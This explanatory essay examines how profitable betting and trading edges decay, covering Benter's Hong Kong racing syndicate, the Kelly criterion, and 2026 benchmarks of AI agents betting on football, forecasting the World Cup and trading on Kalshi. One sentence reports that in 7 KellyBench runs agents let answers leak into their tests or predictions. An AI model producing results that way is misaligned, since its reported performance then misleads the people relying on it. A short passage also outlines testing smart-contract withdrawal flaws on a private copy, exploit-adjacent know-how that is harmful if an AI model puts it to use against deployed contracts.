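# How Markets and Institutions Respond When AI Agents Find Profitable Edges

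## What an edge is and how it can end

People have used software to bet and trade against other people for decades, and AI models now also buy, sell and haggle for their users. An agent here is any program that picks its own bets, trades or deals, whether it is a fixed betting algorithm or a language model with tools. Some agents win consistently. Whoever loses money to them can respond by offering a worse price, refusing the business or walking away. Rivals also copy what worked. So the value of a profitable discovery depends partly on how much it earns at first and partly on how others respond.

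Bill Benter, a professional blackjack player, went to Hong Kong in September 1985 to bet on horse races with a computer program that estimated each horse's chance of winning. He and a partner, Alan Woods, lost $120,000 of their $150,000 in the first season. A much better version of the program won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season. Benter estimated in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018) that his operations have probably made close to a billion dollars in total.

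Benter's winnings came from other bettors. The Hong Kong Jockey Club pools all the bets, keeps about 17 percent and divides the rest among the winners. Its cut does not depend on who wins, so when Benter's betting grew, a club salesperson called to ask how the club could help, and the club installed a terminal that took bets straight from his computers. But in 1997, when his team was up more than $50 million for the season, the club suspended his telephone account and blocked Woods as well. Officials had come to worry that ordinary bettors would learn where their money was going and stop betting.

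The counterparty is whoever takes the other side of a bet, trade or deal and pays when the agent wins. In a betting pool, that means the other bettors. At a bookmaker, it means the firm that quoted the odds, which gives the firm a reason to object. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* reports that traditional sportsbooks often limit or ban consistent winners, whereas Polymarket does not. Polymarket is an exchange where users trade contracts on future events with one another, so the losers are other users. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Winners tended to post limit orders, which name a price and wait for a taker, while losers tended to use market orders, which accept the price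 on offer.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with AI traders in a prediction market. The traders' total profit depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome. Once those three are fixed, one trader can earn more only if another earns less.

An adaptive counterparty is one that changes its prices, rules, access or behaviour in response to being beaten. Some counterparties never adapt because they never notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold it and for $38 when the weaker Haiku 4.5 did. Yet participants rated both models' deals as almost perfectly fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

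In the same experiment, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Some of that gap probably reflects the mix of goods, because Anthropic estimated that an Opus buyer saved only $2.45 on the same item. The markets that mixed the two models were also simulations, and employees handed over goods only for one all-Opus run. Still, the gap suggests that part of the Opus sellers' advantage came from the buyer's weaker model and would disappear if the buyer switched to Opus.

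### The arithmetic

An edge is an expected profit per unit staked or traded, after costs. Finance has the word alpha for much the same thing: return beyond what the general market and the risk taken would explain. For a bet, take the decimal odds *o*, which are the total returned per unit staked if the bet wins, and the true probability *p* of winning. Then

edge = *po* − 1

A bet at decimal odds of 2.10 on an event with a 50% chance of happening has an edge of 5% (0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = 0.05), which is an average profit of five cents per dollar staked. A small drop in the odds can erase an edge of this size. At 2.05 the edge is half as large, and at 2.00 it is zero.

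Costs can be too high for a mispricing to give bettors an edge. Suppose a horse in Benter's pool has attracted 10% of the money. After the club takes its 17%, the horse pays 0.83 / 0.10 = 8.3 times the stake, so a bet on it breaks even only if its true chance of winning is about 12%. The bet has an edge only if the crowd underrates the horse by more than roughly a sixth.

Average income is the edge times the stake times the number of bets. A 5% edge on a thousand $100 bets earns $5,000 on average, and a fall in any of the three factors can wipe that out. Worse odds remove the edge. A bookmaker that caps the stake at $2 leaves the edge intact but cuts the income to $100. The agent may also be allowed to bet less often. When the New York Racing Association restricted the times at which computer teams could bet, the total those teams staked fell by nearly 50%, according to Horse Racing Nation's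 *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*. If their edge on each dollar stayed the same, their income also fell by nearly half.

The agent can also eliminate an edge through its own betting. Capacity is how much money an edge can absorb before using it removes the profit. Suppose the pool holds $1 million, with $100,000 of it on a horse whose true chance is 14%. The first dollar the agent bets has an edge of 16%, but each dollar it adds lowers the payout per dollar on that horse. At a stake of $9,000, the edge is down to 7.6% and the expected profit, about $680, is near its peak. At $18,300, the expected profit is zero, even though no rival has copied the bet and the club has changed nothing.

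The half-life of an edge is the time it takes for the expected profit from it to fall by half. If an edge earns $1,000 a day at first and halves every 30 days, it will bring in about $43,000 in total, however long the agent keeps running, so it was not worth finding if the search cost more than that. This calculation assumes smooth decay, but profit can fall to zero in an afternoon if the agent's account is closed.

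### Why being accurate is not enough

The *p* in the edge formula is the true probability, which the agent does not know. The agent has to decide how much to stake based on its estimate of *p*.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before they become common knowledge. If the wire never errs, the gambler should bet everything at even money each time and double up with every game. If it sometimes errs, betting everything still gives the highest expected sum, but a single loss takes the lot, and a gambler who keeps going will be broke with probability one. Kelly's answer was to maximise the long-run growth rate of the bankroll instead. For a single bet this gives the rule now known as the Kelly criterion:

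fraction of bankroll to stake = edge / (*o* − 1)

In the running example, that is 0.05 / 1.10, or about 4.5%. The bankroll then grows by about 0.11% per bet, which roughly triples it over a thousand bets. Doubling the stake to 9.1% eliminates this growth, even though the agent still has a 5% edge, because a win now multiplies the bankroll by 1.10 and a loss multiplies it by 0.909, so the two cancel out.

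Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of AI models on football betting, put the general result in a form that makes the source of the growth visible. Write *p* for the true probabilities of the outcomes, *q* for the probabilities implied by the market's odds and *b* for the agent's beliefs. If the agent sizes its bets according to its beliefs, its expected growth per bet (the average logarithm of the factor by which the bankroll changes) is

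*g* = D(*p* ‖ *q*) − D(*p* ‖ *b*)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of *p* log(*p*/*q*). It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The first term is the market's error and the second is the agent's. The bankroll grows when the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, so even a very accurate agent loses money if the market is slightly more accurate.

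At odds of 2.10, which imply a probability of 47.6%, a bet on an event whose true probability is 50% has an edge of 5%. An agent that sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion can still lose money on such bets if it overestimates the edge. If it believes the probability is 51%, its bankroll grows. If it believes 52.4%, it is as wrong as the market, in the other direction, and its growth is zero. If it believes 55%, it thinks the edge is 15.5% and stakes 14% of its bankroll each time, so over many bets it loses about 0.4% of its bankroll per bet.

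The formula leaves out the bookmaker's margin, which was around 5.3% in the odds that Grady and colleagues used, so an agent has to be closer to the truth than the price by enough to cover that margin. All the frontier models they tested in early 2026 lost money on average. Kelly treated a track's commission as a separate case, in which the gambler holds back part of the bankroll and bets nothing if *po* is below 1 for every outcome. His calculation also assumes that the odds stay fixed while the gambler bets. He knew that they would not stay fixed in a pool, because repeated betting on an underpriced outcome lowers its odds, and he suspected that something similar happens in stock markets.

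Benter's practice fits this fairly well. He stopped building odds from scratch and instead started from the public's odds, correcting them with his own model, which he considered his most important innovation. In the formula, this sets *b* near *q*, and each correction in the right direction then adds growth. He also staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to guard against errors in his estimates, and limited his bets because they affected the odds.

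Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that a trader can make systematic profits with a model that predicts less accurately than the market price. A market maker, a firm or person that continuously quotes prices at which others may trade, has to price everything, and an error in either direction costs money, whereas the trader can choose which quotes to accept. The trader only needs to be on the right side of the price often enough, which is easier when the model's errors have little correlation with the market's. Hubáček and Šír therefore train models to differ from the market, giving up some accuracy.

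The agent that believed 55% has a worse forecast than the market's, so Kelly staking would shrink its bankroll over time. With a flat stake of 1% of its bankroll, however, it would collect its 5% edge and grow. The divergence formula applies to agents that bet in proportion to their beliefs. Agents with cruder forecasts can also win if they stake more cautiously, so a counterparty may face more winners than a ranking of forecasters would suggest.

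### Where edges come from

An edge can come from better information, faster action or a flaw in the rules. Its source is a rough guide to how long it will last.

Better information includes both data that others lack and better models of data that everyone has. Benter sought both. He travelled to England to copy out old Hong Kong weather records, but they turned out to have no predictive value. Adding the number of days since a horse's last race did improve his model. An edge built this way can last for years because rivals have to repeat the work. Benter had roughly a decade in Hong Kong before competition began to erode his profits. But the information can also reach rivals. Staff moved between Benter's team and Woods's, Benter published his system in 1995, and large bets shift the odds, which everyone can see.

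An opportunity that depends on speed lasts only until the price reflects the news, as with the gambler's private wire. The ability to catch such opportunities lasts until a rival gets faster, so it takes constant spending to keep, and the operator can still end it with a simple rule change. Computer teams account for about 25 to 35 percent of the money in American racing pools, according to Daily Racing Form (2025), and they can place thousands of bets in the last update before a race. New York's first restriction on them, in 2021, closed the win pool to these teams two minutes before the start.

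An edge that comes from a flaw in the rules might end the most abruptly. It pays in full until the operator finds and repairs the flaw, which could take only days if the flaw is in software, and then it pays nothing. Repairs cost the operator something, though, so it may prefer to remove the people who exploit the flaw. Card counting in blackjack works because the cards already dealt change the odds on those to come. Edward Thorp explained the method in a book in 1962, and Benter was still making about $80,000 a year from it in the 1980s. Then a detective agency put him on a blacklist that it circulated to casinos, and he could hardly play in Las Vegas any more, even though the flaw was still there.

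### How an edge ends

An edge, or one agent's use of it, can end in several ways:

- Rivals find it or copy it, and compete the profit away.
- The counterparty restricts access.
- The counterparty reprices.
- The counterparty leaves.
- The counterparty, or whoever runs the market, changes the rules.
- Both sides enter an arms race and spend the profit on staying ahead.

Several of these can happen to the same agent. After the 1997 suspension, Benter had runners feed printed tickets into the machines at betting shops. This was almost as profitable as betting by telephone, and the club lifted its ban in 2001. Competition seems to have hurt him more. As others formed syndicates, the club published technical data for anyone to use and colour-coded its odds boards so that the public could see which horses the syndicates were backing.

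## How well AI agents find edges

In 2026 several research groups had AI agents bet on football or trade on prediction markets to test whether the agents could find edges. Both suit this test because the prices are public and every bet has a clear result. By the summer the best models forecast matches about as accurately as bookmakers' odds did, but a bettor has to be more accurate than the odds to make money from a bookmaker.

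### A replayed season

KellyBench, the football betting test by Grady and colleagues, replays the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League one matchday at a time. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the closing odds, which are the last odds before kickoff. It can write code, train prediction models and bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or a total of more or fewer than 2.5 goals. After the bets settle, it receives the results and player statistics. It has match records going back to 1993 but no internet access. It must place at least one bet per matchday, though a penny is enough.

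Each of five models played the season five times. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and 6 lost the whole bankroll.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Expert rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
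| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

The three profitable runs came from three different models, each of which lost money on average. A profitable season is weak evidence of an edge. When Grady and colleagues simulated 50,000 seasons by resampling Opus 4.6's daily returns, about a third ended in profit.

The bookmaker's margin made the task harder, but the agents' forecasts were also less accurate than the odds. Grady and colleagues compared the two by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. On the bets the agents placed, their log loss was higher than the market's by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and by 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. Reversing the sign of this difference gives an estimate of the growth rate *g* from the divergence formula. An agent that staked in proportion to such beliefs would therefore have lost money even if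 the bookmaker had charged no margin.

Searching for edges also costs money. One GPT-5.4 run cost about $2,000 and placed 115 bets on average. Even with a 5% edge on every bet, the agent would have needed an average stake of about $350 to break even.

### What went wrong

An agent bets where its probability differs most from the market's, which is often where it has the least information. Luton Town had just been promoted and had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained none of its Premier League matches. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way to handle promoted teams. In one GLM-5 run, the agent worked out on the first matchday that its apparent edge on Luton came from missing data. It added a rule to skip Luton but kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. Opus 4.6 judged an apparent edge on a Burnley match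 implausible but followed its model anyway.

Agents also failed to carry out their own plans. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but in 9 runs the agent used no principled rule for sizing its bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but never managed to call it from its betting code. That run ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton.

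The agents were also slow to adapt. Grady and colleagues write that most runs fitted a model once and never updated it, although their count of failures includes only 7 such runs out of 25. Changes of approach were rarer. One Opus 4.6 run cut its stakes after a series of losses, and another found that its model had no edge over the closing odds and began blending the market's probabilities into its own. A GPT-5.4 run also concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which was about the best an agent without an edge could do under the rules.

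Runs that fully adapted lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never adapted lost 70.0%. Adapting probably helped, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because the stronger models did most of the adapting.

Returns over one season depend heavily on luck, so Grady and colleagues also graded the strategies themselves. They wrote a rubric of 45 criteria, worth 52 points in total, after consulting people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. Strategies earned points for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, tracking how each team's strength changes, treating promoted teams separately and correcting for false positives. No model averaged more than 26.5% of the points. About 8% of runs that scored between 11 and 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs that scored 5 or fewer. Careful staking both earns points and lowers the risk of bankruptcy, which explains some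 of the link.

Giving Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 research papers did not improve its results, and neither did running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Giving it the rubric raised its score to 55.0% and cut its average loss over three runs to 0.7%. Three runs are few, but they suggest that the model could carry out a much better strategy than the ones it chose unaided.

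A person with two years' experience building football models, working for a week, scored 73.1% on the rubric and made a 5.1% profit. They bet only 39 times, and by their own model's estimate the strategy would lose money in 38% of seasons, so the profit does not prove that the market was beatable. An AI researcher with no betting background lost 4.3%. Dixon–Coles, a standard statistical model of football scores from 1997, lost 15.4% but still did better than three of the five AI models.

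### Forecasting the 2026 World Cup

These models' training data extended past the end of the 2023–24 season, so they may have memorized some results. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then wrote that it had to rely on its prediction model instead. Grady and colleagues had told the agents that they would be banned if they bet using anything other than a rule-based strategy, and the researchers saw no sign of cheating. Memorized results should have raised returns, so they do not explain the losses. But if a later model profits on the same season, it will be hard to tell whether it found an edge or recalled the scores.

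Two studies avoided this problem by recording forecasts of the 2026 World Cup before each match kicked off. Both used the Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = sum over outcomes of (probability given − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Suppose a forecast gives 50% to a home win, 30% to a draw and 20% to an away win. The score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if the home team wins, and 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.98 if the away team wins. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that gives 100% to a wrong outcome scores 2, and one that gives each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.667. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

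*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models, covering all 104 matches with and without web search. A day before kickoff, the models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 (lower is better), and no two models differed by a statistically significant amount. Web search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512. Waiting until two hours before kickoff improved it by only another 0.002.

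They then compared those late forecasts, made with web search, against closing odds from 15 to 25 bookmakers per match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497, the odds scored 0.498, and the other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529. Gemini's lead of 0.001 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.008, so the result is effectively a tie. Gemini was also the best of seven models, which makes it more likely that its small lead was due to chance.

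These agents came much closer to the market than the models in the replayed season did, but they could look up the market's odds. With web search, the share of written explanations that mentioned betting markets or odds rose by 60 percentage points. A model that repeats the odds will score about as well as they do without having found an edge.

A model that independently matched the accuracy of the odds would not necessarily have an edge. Schröder and colleagues scored the odds after removing the bookmakers' margins, and bettors cannot get those prices. Such a model could still profit by choosing its bets, as Hubáček and Šír showed, if its errors differ enough from the market's.

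### Agents predict alike

The other World Cup study suggests that the errors do not differ much. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok on every match through their consumer apps. About a day before kickoff, each agent searched the web, gave its probabilities and decided how much of a virtual $100 to bet. All four chose the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and GPT-5.5 and Grok agreed with each other in every match. Each agent's probabilities for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds.

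None of the four agents had a better Brier score than the market, which scored 0.469; the best agent, Claude, scored 0.471. These scores are not comparable with those from Schröder and colleagues, whose closing odds scored 0.498 on the same 104 matches. Copying the odds cannot easily explain all of the similarity between the agents' forecasts and the market's. Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but its forecasts were still close to them. It may have drawn the same conclusions as bettors from the same football news, or used odds that it did not mention.

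The seven models in the larger study also made similar forecasts. Their probabilities for the same match had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over a typical model, because their errors mostly did not cancel out. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues asked the models to name the winner of each group, using several versions of the prompt. For one group, all 28 answers were Portugal, but Colombia won.

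Chinese models behaved similarly in a public contest run by Lenovo and the streaming service Migu. 刘 (2026), in *12个国产AI猜了100场球*, reported that 12 AI systems together correctly predicted 65.7% of the first 100 results, compared with 58.9% for human users. All 12 were wrong on 15 matches, 11 of which were draws.

Any sensible forecaster who must pick one outcome will miss most draws, because a draw is rarely the most likely result. Agents that miss the same draws therefore don't necessarily share a flaw. Nearly identical probabilities are better evidence of one. Agents with nearly the same probabilities will find the same bets attractive, so they split whatever edge exists and use up its capacity sooner.

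Although the four agents in Ding and colleagues' study made nearly the same forecasts, their betting results varied widely:

| Agent | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |

Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite, and it lost 24% of the money staked on those. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also lost money on such bets. Grok made 33% on them, but it placed only five.

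The three profits do not show that these agents had an edge. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match, which takes no skill, would have made $1,041, a return of about 10%. At this World Cup, favourites won more often than their odds implied, so anyone who mostly backed them did well. The knockout bets also settled at opening odds, which might no longer have been available when the agents chose.

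### Trading on an exchange

On an exchange, the agent also has to decide how to place its orders, and an agent that trades often can lose its money to fees. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded orders and trades from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. Its four test cases, from January 2026, cover the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two American football markets. A contract pays $1 if the event happens. Anyone who accepts a price already on offer pays a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), which comes to 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A buyer at 50 cents has an edge only if the true probability is above 51.75%. Traders who post a price and wait pay a quarter of that fee.

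The only language model in the test, gpt-4.1-nano, lost 2.77% of its money over 2,077 contracts. An agent that traded at random lost only 0.13%, mainly because it traded just 83 contracts. A simple rule that bought when the price fell unusually far below its recent average, and sold when it rose unusually far above, made 1.67%. Almost all of that gain came from the Bitcoin market, so it is weak evidence that the rule works. The gpt-4.1-nano result is even weaker evidence of what AI agents can do, because the model was small, cheap and already old by 2026.

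The other tests used leading models from the first half of 2026. The newest with complete results, Qwen 3.7 Max and Claude Opus 4.8, date from May. Schröder and colleagues also tried the newer Claude Fable 5 but left it out of the comparison because it completed only 580 of its 1,248 forecasts. Developers have since released stronger models, so these losses do not show the limit of what agents can do now.

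All these tests also leave out the counterparty's response. In a replay, the recorded odds and orders stay the same however much the agent wins. The World Cup bets used virtual money, so no bookmaker had a reason to react. An agent that found an edge in such a test could earn less from it in a real market.

### Flaws that an agent can check

A bettor cannot quickly tell a real edge from luck. On a $1 bet at odds of 2.10 with a 5% edge, the standard deviation of a single result is $1.05. It takes about 1,760 such bets for the expected profit to reach two standard errors above zero, and a Premier League season has only 380 matches.

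Trying many ideas on old data does not solve this, because some will look good by chance. The human modeller in Grady and colleagues' study designed about 260 inputs and kept fewer than ten. If all 260 had been useless, about 13 would still have passed a test at the usual 5% significance level. The AI agents were less strict. Many of them found a strategy that would have made money in past seasons, then lost money when they used it. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent also let the answers leak into its tests or predictions.

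Some edges need no forecast and are much easier to confirm. In arbitrage, a trader buys and sells related things at inconsistent prices for a near-certain profit. If "yes" costs 46 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 50 cents on another, and both contracts settle by the same rules, a trader who buys both pays 96 cents and receives $1 whatever happens. An agent can calculate this profit before risking any money, but it has to include fees, which would take about 3.5 of the 4 cents if both purchases were charged Kalshi's higher fee. It also has to complete both purchases before either price moves.

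A flaw in software can be easier still to confirm. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. If a mistake in the program might let someone withdraw more than they are owed, an agent can try the withdrawal on a private copy and check the balance. One successful test shows that the flaw exists in that version of the program, so the agent doesn't need to wait for a season of results or know more than the market.

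Quick checks also let an agent succeed with mostly bad ideas. Suppose only one of its thousand ideas works. An agent looking for a software flaw can test them all and keep the one that works. But if it is looking for a betting edge, a 5% significance test will pass about 50 of the useless ideas and may miss the good one, and the agent will have to stake money to learn whether any of the ideas that passed work.

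Simulation is only a partial test of an edge that comes from a flaw in written rules. The rules of blackjack are fixed, so a card counter can work out the advantage by simulation before entering a casino. But people enforce the rules at casinos and betting sites, and a simulation cannot show whether they will let the player continue.

For these reasons, losses on football betting are a poor guide to how well the same models would find flaws in code. Grady and colleagues describe the models as extremely competent at procedural tasks, meaning well-specified jobs such as writing a program to a given description. The models were weak at deciding which of their own forecasts to trust and at rechecking that decision over a whole season.

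## How competition and copying shrink an edge

If an agent finds an edge by following a procedure, a rival with similar data and a similar model can probably find it too, without seeing the agent's trades or code. Once both trade on the same mispricing, their ordinary buying and selling shrinks the edge, even if nobody bans the agent or changes a rule.

### How trading closes a gap

Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $99, and each purchase of 1,000 shares pushes the price up by 10 cents. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all buyers pay the price that results from their combined orders, as in an auction. A lone trader who buys *x* thousand shares then makes

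profit = 1,000 × *x* × (1 − 0.1*x*) dollars

The term in brackets is the edge on each share, the remaining gap between price and value. The trader earns the most, $2,500, by buying 5,000 shares, which raises the price to $99.50. Buying more would reduce the total profit, because the higher price on all the shares would outweigh the gain from the extra ones.

Now a second trader discovers the same mispricing. If each places the most profitable order given what the other is doing, each buys 3,333 shares and the price rises to $99.67. More traders close more of the gap:

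| Traders | Edge left per share | Profit of each trader | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 33 cents | $1,111 | $2,222 |
| 5 | 17 cents | $278 | $1,389 |
| 10 | 9 cents | $83 | $826 |

With *n* traders, the remaining gap is 1/(*n* + 1) dollars and each trader earns $10,000/(*n* + 1)². The original trader therefore loses more than half of its profit when the first rival arrives. Most of the lost profit goes to the rival, and the rest goes to the people selling the shares, who now get a better price.

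Many edges come from a recurring pattern, such as a price that keeps rising for two days after good news. Traders who know the pattern buy on the first morning. Their rivals then try to buy before them, as happens in crypto arbitrage, until most of the rise happens as soon as the news comes out. An agent that keeps to the old schedule then buys at a price that already reflects the news.

Trading costs stop this process early. If it costs 10 cents to trade a share, nobody gains by closing the last 10 cents of the gap, so a price can stay slightly wrong without offering anyone an edge.

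### Why some edge has to survive

Finding a mispricing also costs money, which limits how far competition can shrink an edge. Grossman and Stiglitz made this argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), and Meng and Chen use it as the starting point for their model of AI trading in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026).

If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who simply looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect none of it, and the first trader to pay for some could make a large profit. The market therefore settles where the profit from being informed just covers the cost of becoming informed, which requires prices to stay somewhat wrong. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random buying and selling hides part of what the informed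 traders know. Without it, everyone else could learn their findings from the price for free.

In the share example, suppose each trader must spend $200 on research to discover the true value. Six traders can do this profitably, because each earns $204 before research costs. A seventh would reduce that to $156 each, so it stays out, and 14 cents of the gap remains. If research costs only $20, there is room for 21 traders, and only 4.5 cents remains. The simplest reason to expect AI to shrink edges is that it makes research cheaper. More traders then enter and compete until the edge is only large enough to cover the lower cost.

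The break-even condition applies to the last trader to join. A trader with cheaper research than its rivals, or a head start on them, can earn much more, as Benter did for about a decade in Hong Kong.

### Stock predictors after publication

Finance researchers have published hundreds of variables that seem to predict which shares will beat others, and traders can learn from each article where to look. McLean and Pontiff (2016), summarised in the finance blog post *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, built a portfolio from each of 97 such predictors. Compared with the years covered by the original studies, returns were 26% lower in the period between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

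A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original data would thus have earned 0.74% from then until publication and 0.42% afterward. Much of the drop to 0.74% probably reflects luck in the original results, since investors could not yet have read the article except in early drafts. The further drop to 0.42% fits the view that investors learned of the mispricing from the article and reduced it by trading on it. Even so, more than half of the 0.74% remained after publication.

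Later evidence supports the idea that competition erodes these returns but makes publication look less important. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* describes several strategies whose returns weakened sharply after the early 2000s. One is pairs trading, in which a trader picks two shares that usually move together, buys the one that has fallen behind and bets against the other. Traders at Morgan Stanley were doing this in the 1980s, and a well-known academic study still found it profitable in data ending in 2002. Later studies found that its returns had fallen sharply.

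Edges also shrank for strategies that nobody had singled out in print. In a working paper that the post describes, Chen and Dim formed 136,000 portfolios by mechanically combining accounting and market data, and the best of them weakened from about 2004. Copying from journals can hardly explain this. The post's explanation is that cheap computers, easier access to data and automated trading let firms find such patterns themselves. The post also notes that traders have little reason to disclose a strategy with limited capacity, so the published predictors may not be typical of the edges that firms use.

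### A news strategy built on GPT-4

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tests an edge that is unusually easy to copy because it needs only headlines and a chatbot. The October 2025 version covers 159,137 headlines about American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, classified each headline as good, bad or unclear news for the company's share price. Its training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have been able to recall how the shares moved after each headline.

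Most news arrived while the market was closed. A simulated portfolio bought the companies with good news at the next opening and bet against those with bad news. Prices had jumped by then, so the profit had to come from drift, as prices kept moving over the next day or two while slower investors caught up. The portfolio gained an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, or around 700% in total. If buying and then selling a share cost 0.05%, the total gain fell to a little over 300%, and at 0.20% the strategy was unprofitable.

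Lopez-Lira and Tang tracked the strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk:

Sharpe ratio = average return above the risk-free rate / standard deviation of returns

Analysts usually state the Sharpe ratio per year, which for daily returns means multiplying the daily ratio by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, the GPT-4 strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs. The ratio fell steadily, as the table shows. The standard errors come from a common approximation that treats each day's return as independent of the others.

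| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' use of language models caused some of this decline. Their theory treats the market price as a weighted average of what traders believe. If more traders consult a capable model, the average moves toward the model's reading of the news, and the gap the strategy profits from shrinks.

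The timing only partly fits this explanation. Slightly more than half of the total fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 2022 and GPT-4 until March 2023, so nobody could have run this exact strategy when it was most profitable. GPT-3.5 appeared in March 2022, and Lopez-Lira and Tang cite a study which found that hedge funds and other asset managers sharply increased their use of generative AI that year. That might explain some of the early decline, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, given how much further use spread in 2023.

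The figures are also noisy. The starting value of 6.54 comes from a single quarter. The fall from the first period to the last barely reaches two standard errors, and no fall between consecutive periods is that large. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions could have contributed. A stronger test would compare news that AI users trade on heavily with news that they ignore.

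Their results are more informative about where the edge survived. Drift in the direction of GPT-4's verdict was more than five times as strong for small companies as for others. Bets against companies with bad news earned 0.26% a day, compared with 0.08% for purchases after good news. Small companies' shares have little capacity, and betting against a share costs more than buying it, so from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument one would expect larger leftover profits in both cases.

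### A formula for the half-life

Meng and Chen try to put a number on how much AI speeds up this decay. In their model,

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which an edge would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra rate that those traders add. The natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, appears because anything that shrinks at a constant rate *r* halves in 0.693/*r*. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months when δ is zero. A half-life of 18 months requires a combined rate of 0.0385, so δ must be about 0.0265.

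An edge that initially earns $1,000 a month would then bring in about $26,000 over its life instead of about $83,000.

Meng and Chen build δ from several parts:

δ = *N*φρ*a* / λ

In the formula, *N* is the number of institutions that trade, φ is the share of them that use AI to make forecasts, ρ is how similar the AI systems' signals are, *a* is how aggressively they trade and λ is how far an order moves the price. The paper puts φ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6. The formula describes signal crowding, in which firms that train similar models on the same prices, filings and news spot the same opportunity at the same time, and their combined orders close it quickly. The AI agents that forecast the World Cup were similar in this way, often giving nearly identical probabilities.

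Feedback adds to the crowding because firms retrain their AI systems on recent prices, which already reflect earlier AI trading. In the model, the link that a retrained system finds between a signal and later returns has only θ/(θ + δ) of its original strength, or 31% with the numbers above. A signal can still hold its strength if new mispricings appear fast enough. Meng and Chen expect this to happen with patterns caused by forced trades, such as year-end sales for tax reasons. When a signal does fade, the money invested in it moves to other signals, which then fade faster.

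Some parts of the formula are hard to defend. A hundred traders who independently spotted the same mispricing would close the gap, as the traders in the share example do, but under the formula they would add nothing to the decay, because δ is zero when ρ is zero. In the model's equations, ρ determines how far the AI systems share the same errors, and they all share the true signal whatever ρ is. Dividing by λ is also odd. When each order moves the price further, trading should close a gap sooner, but the formula makes it close later.

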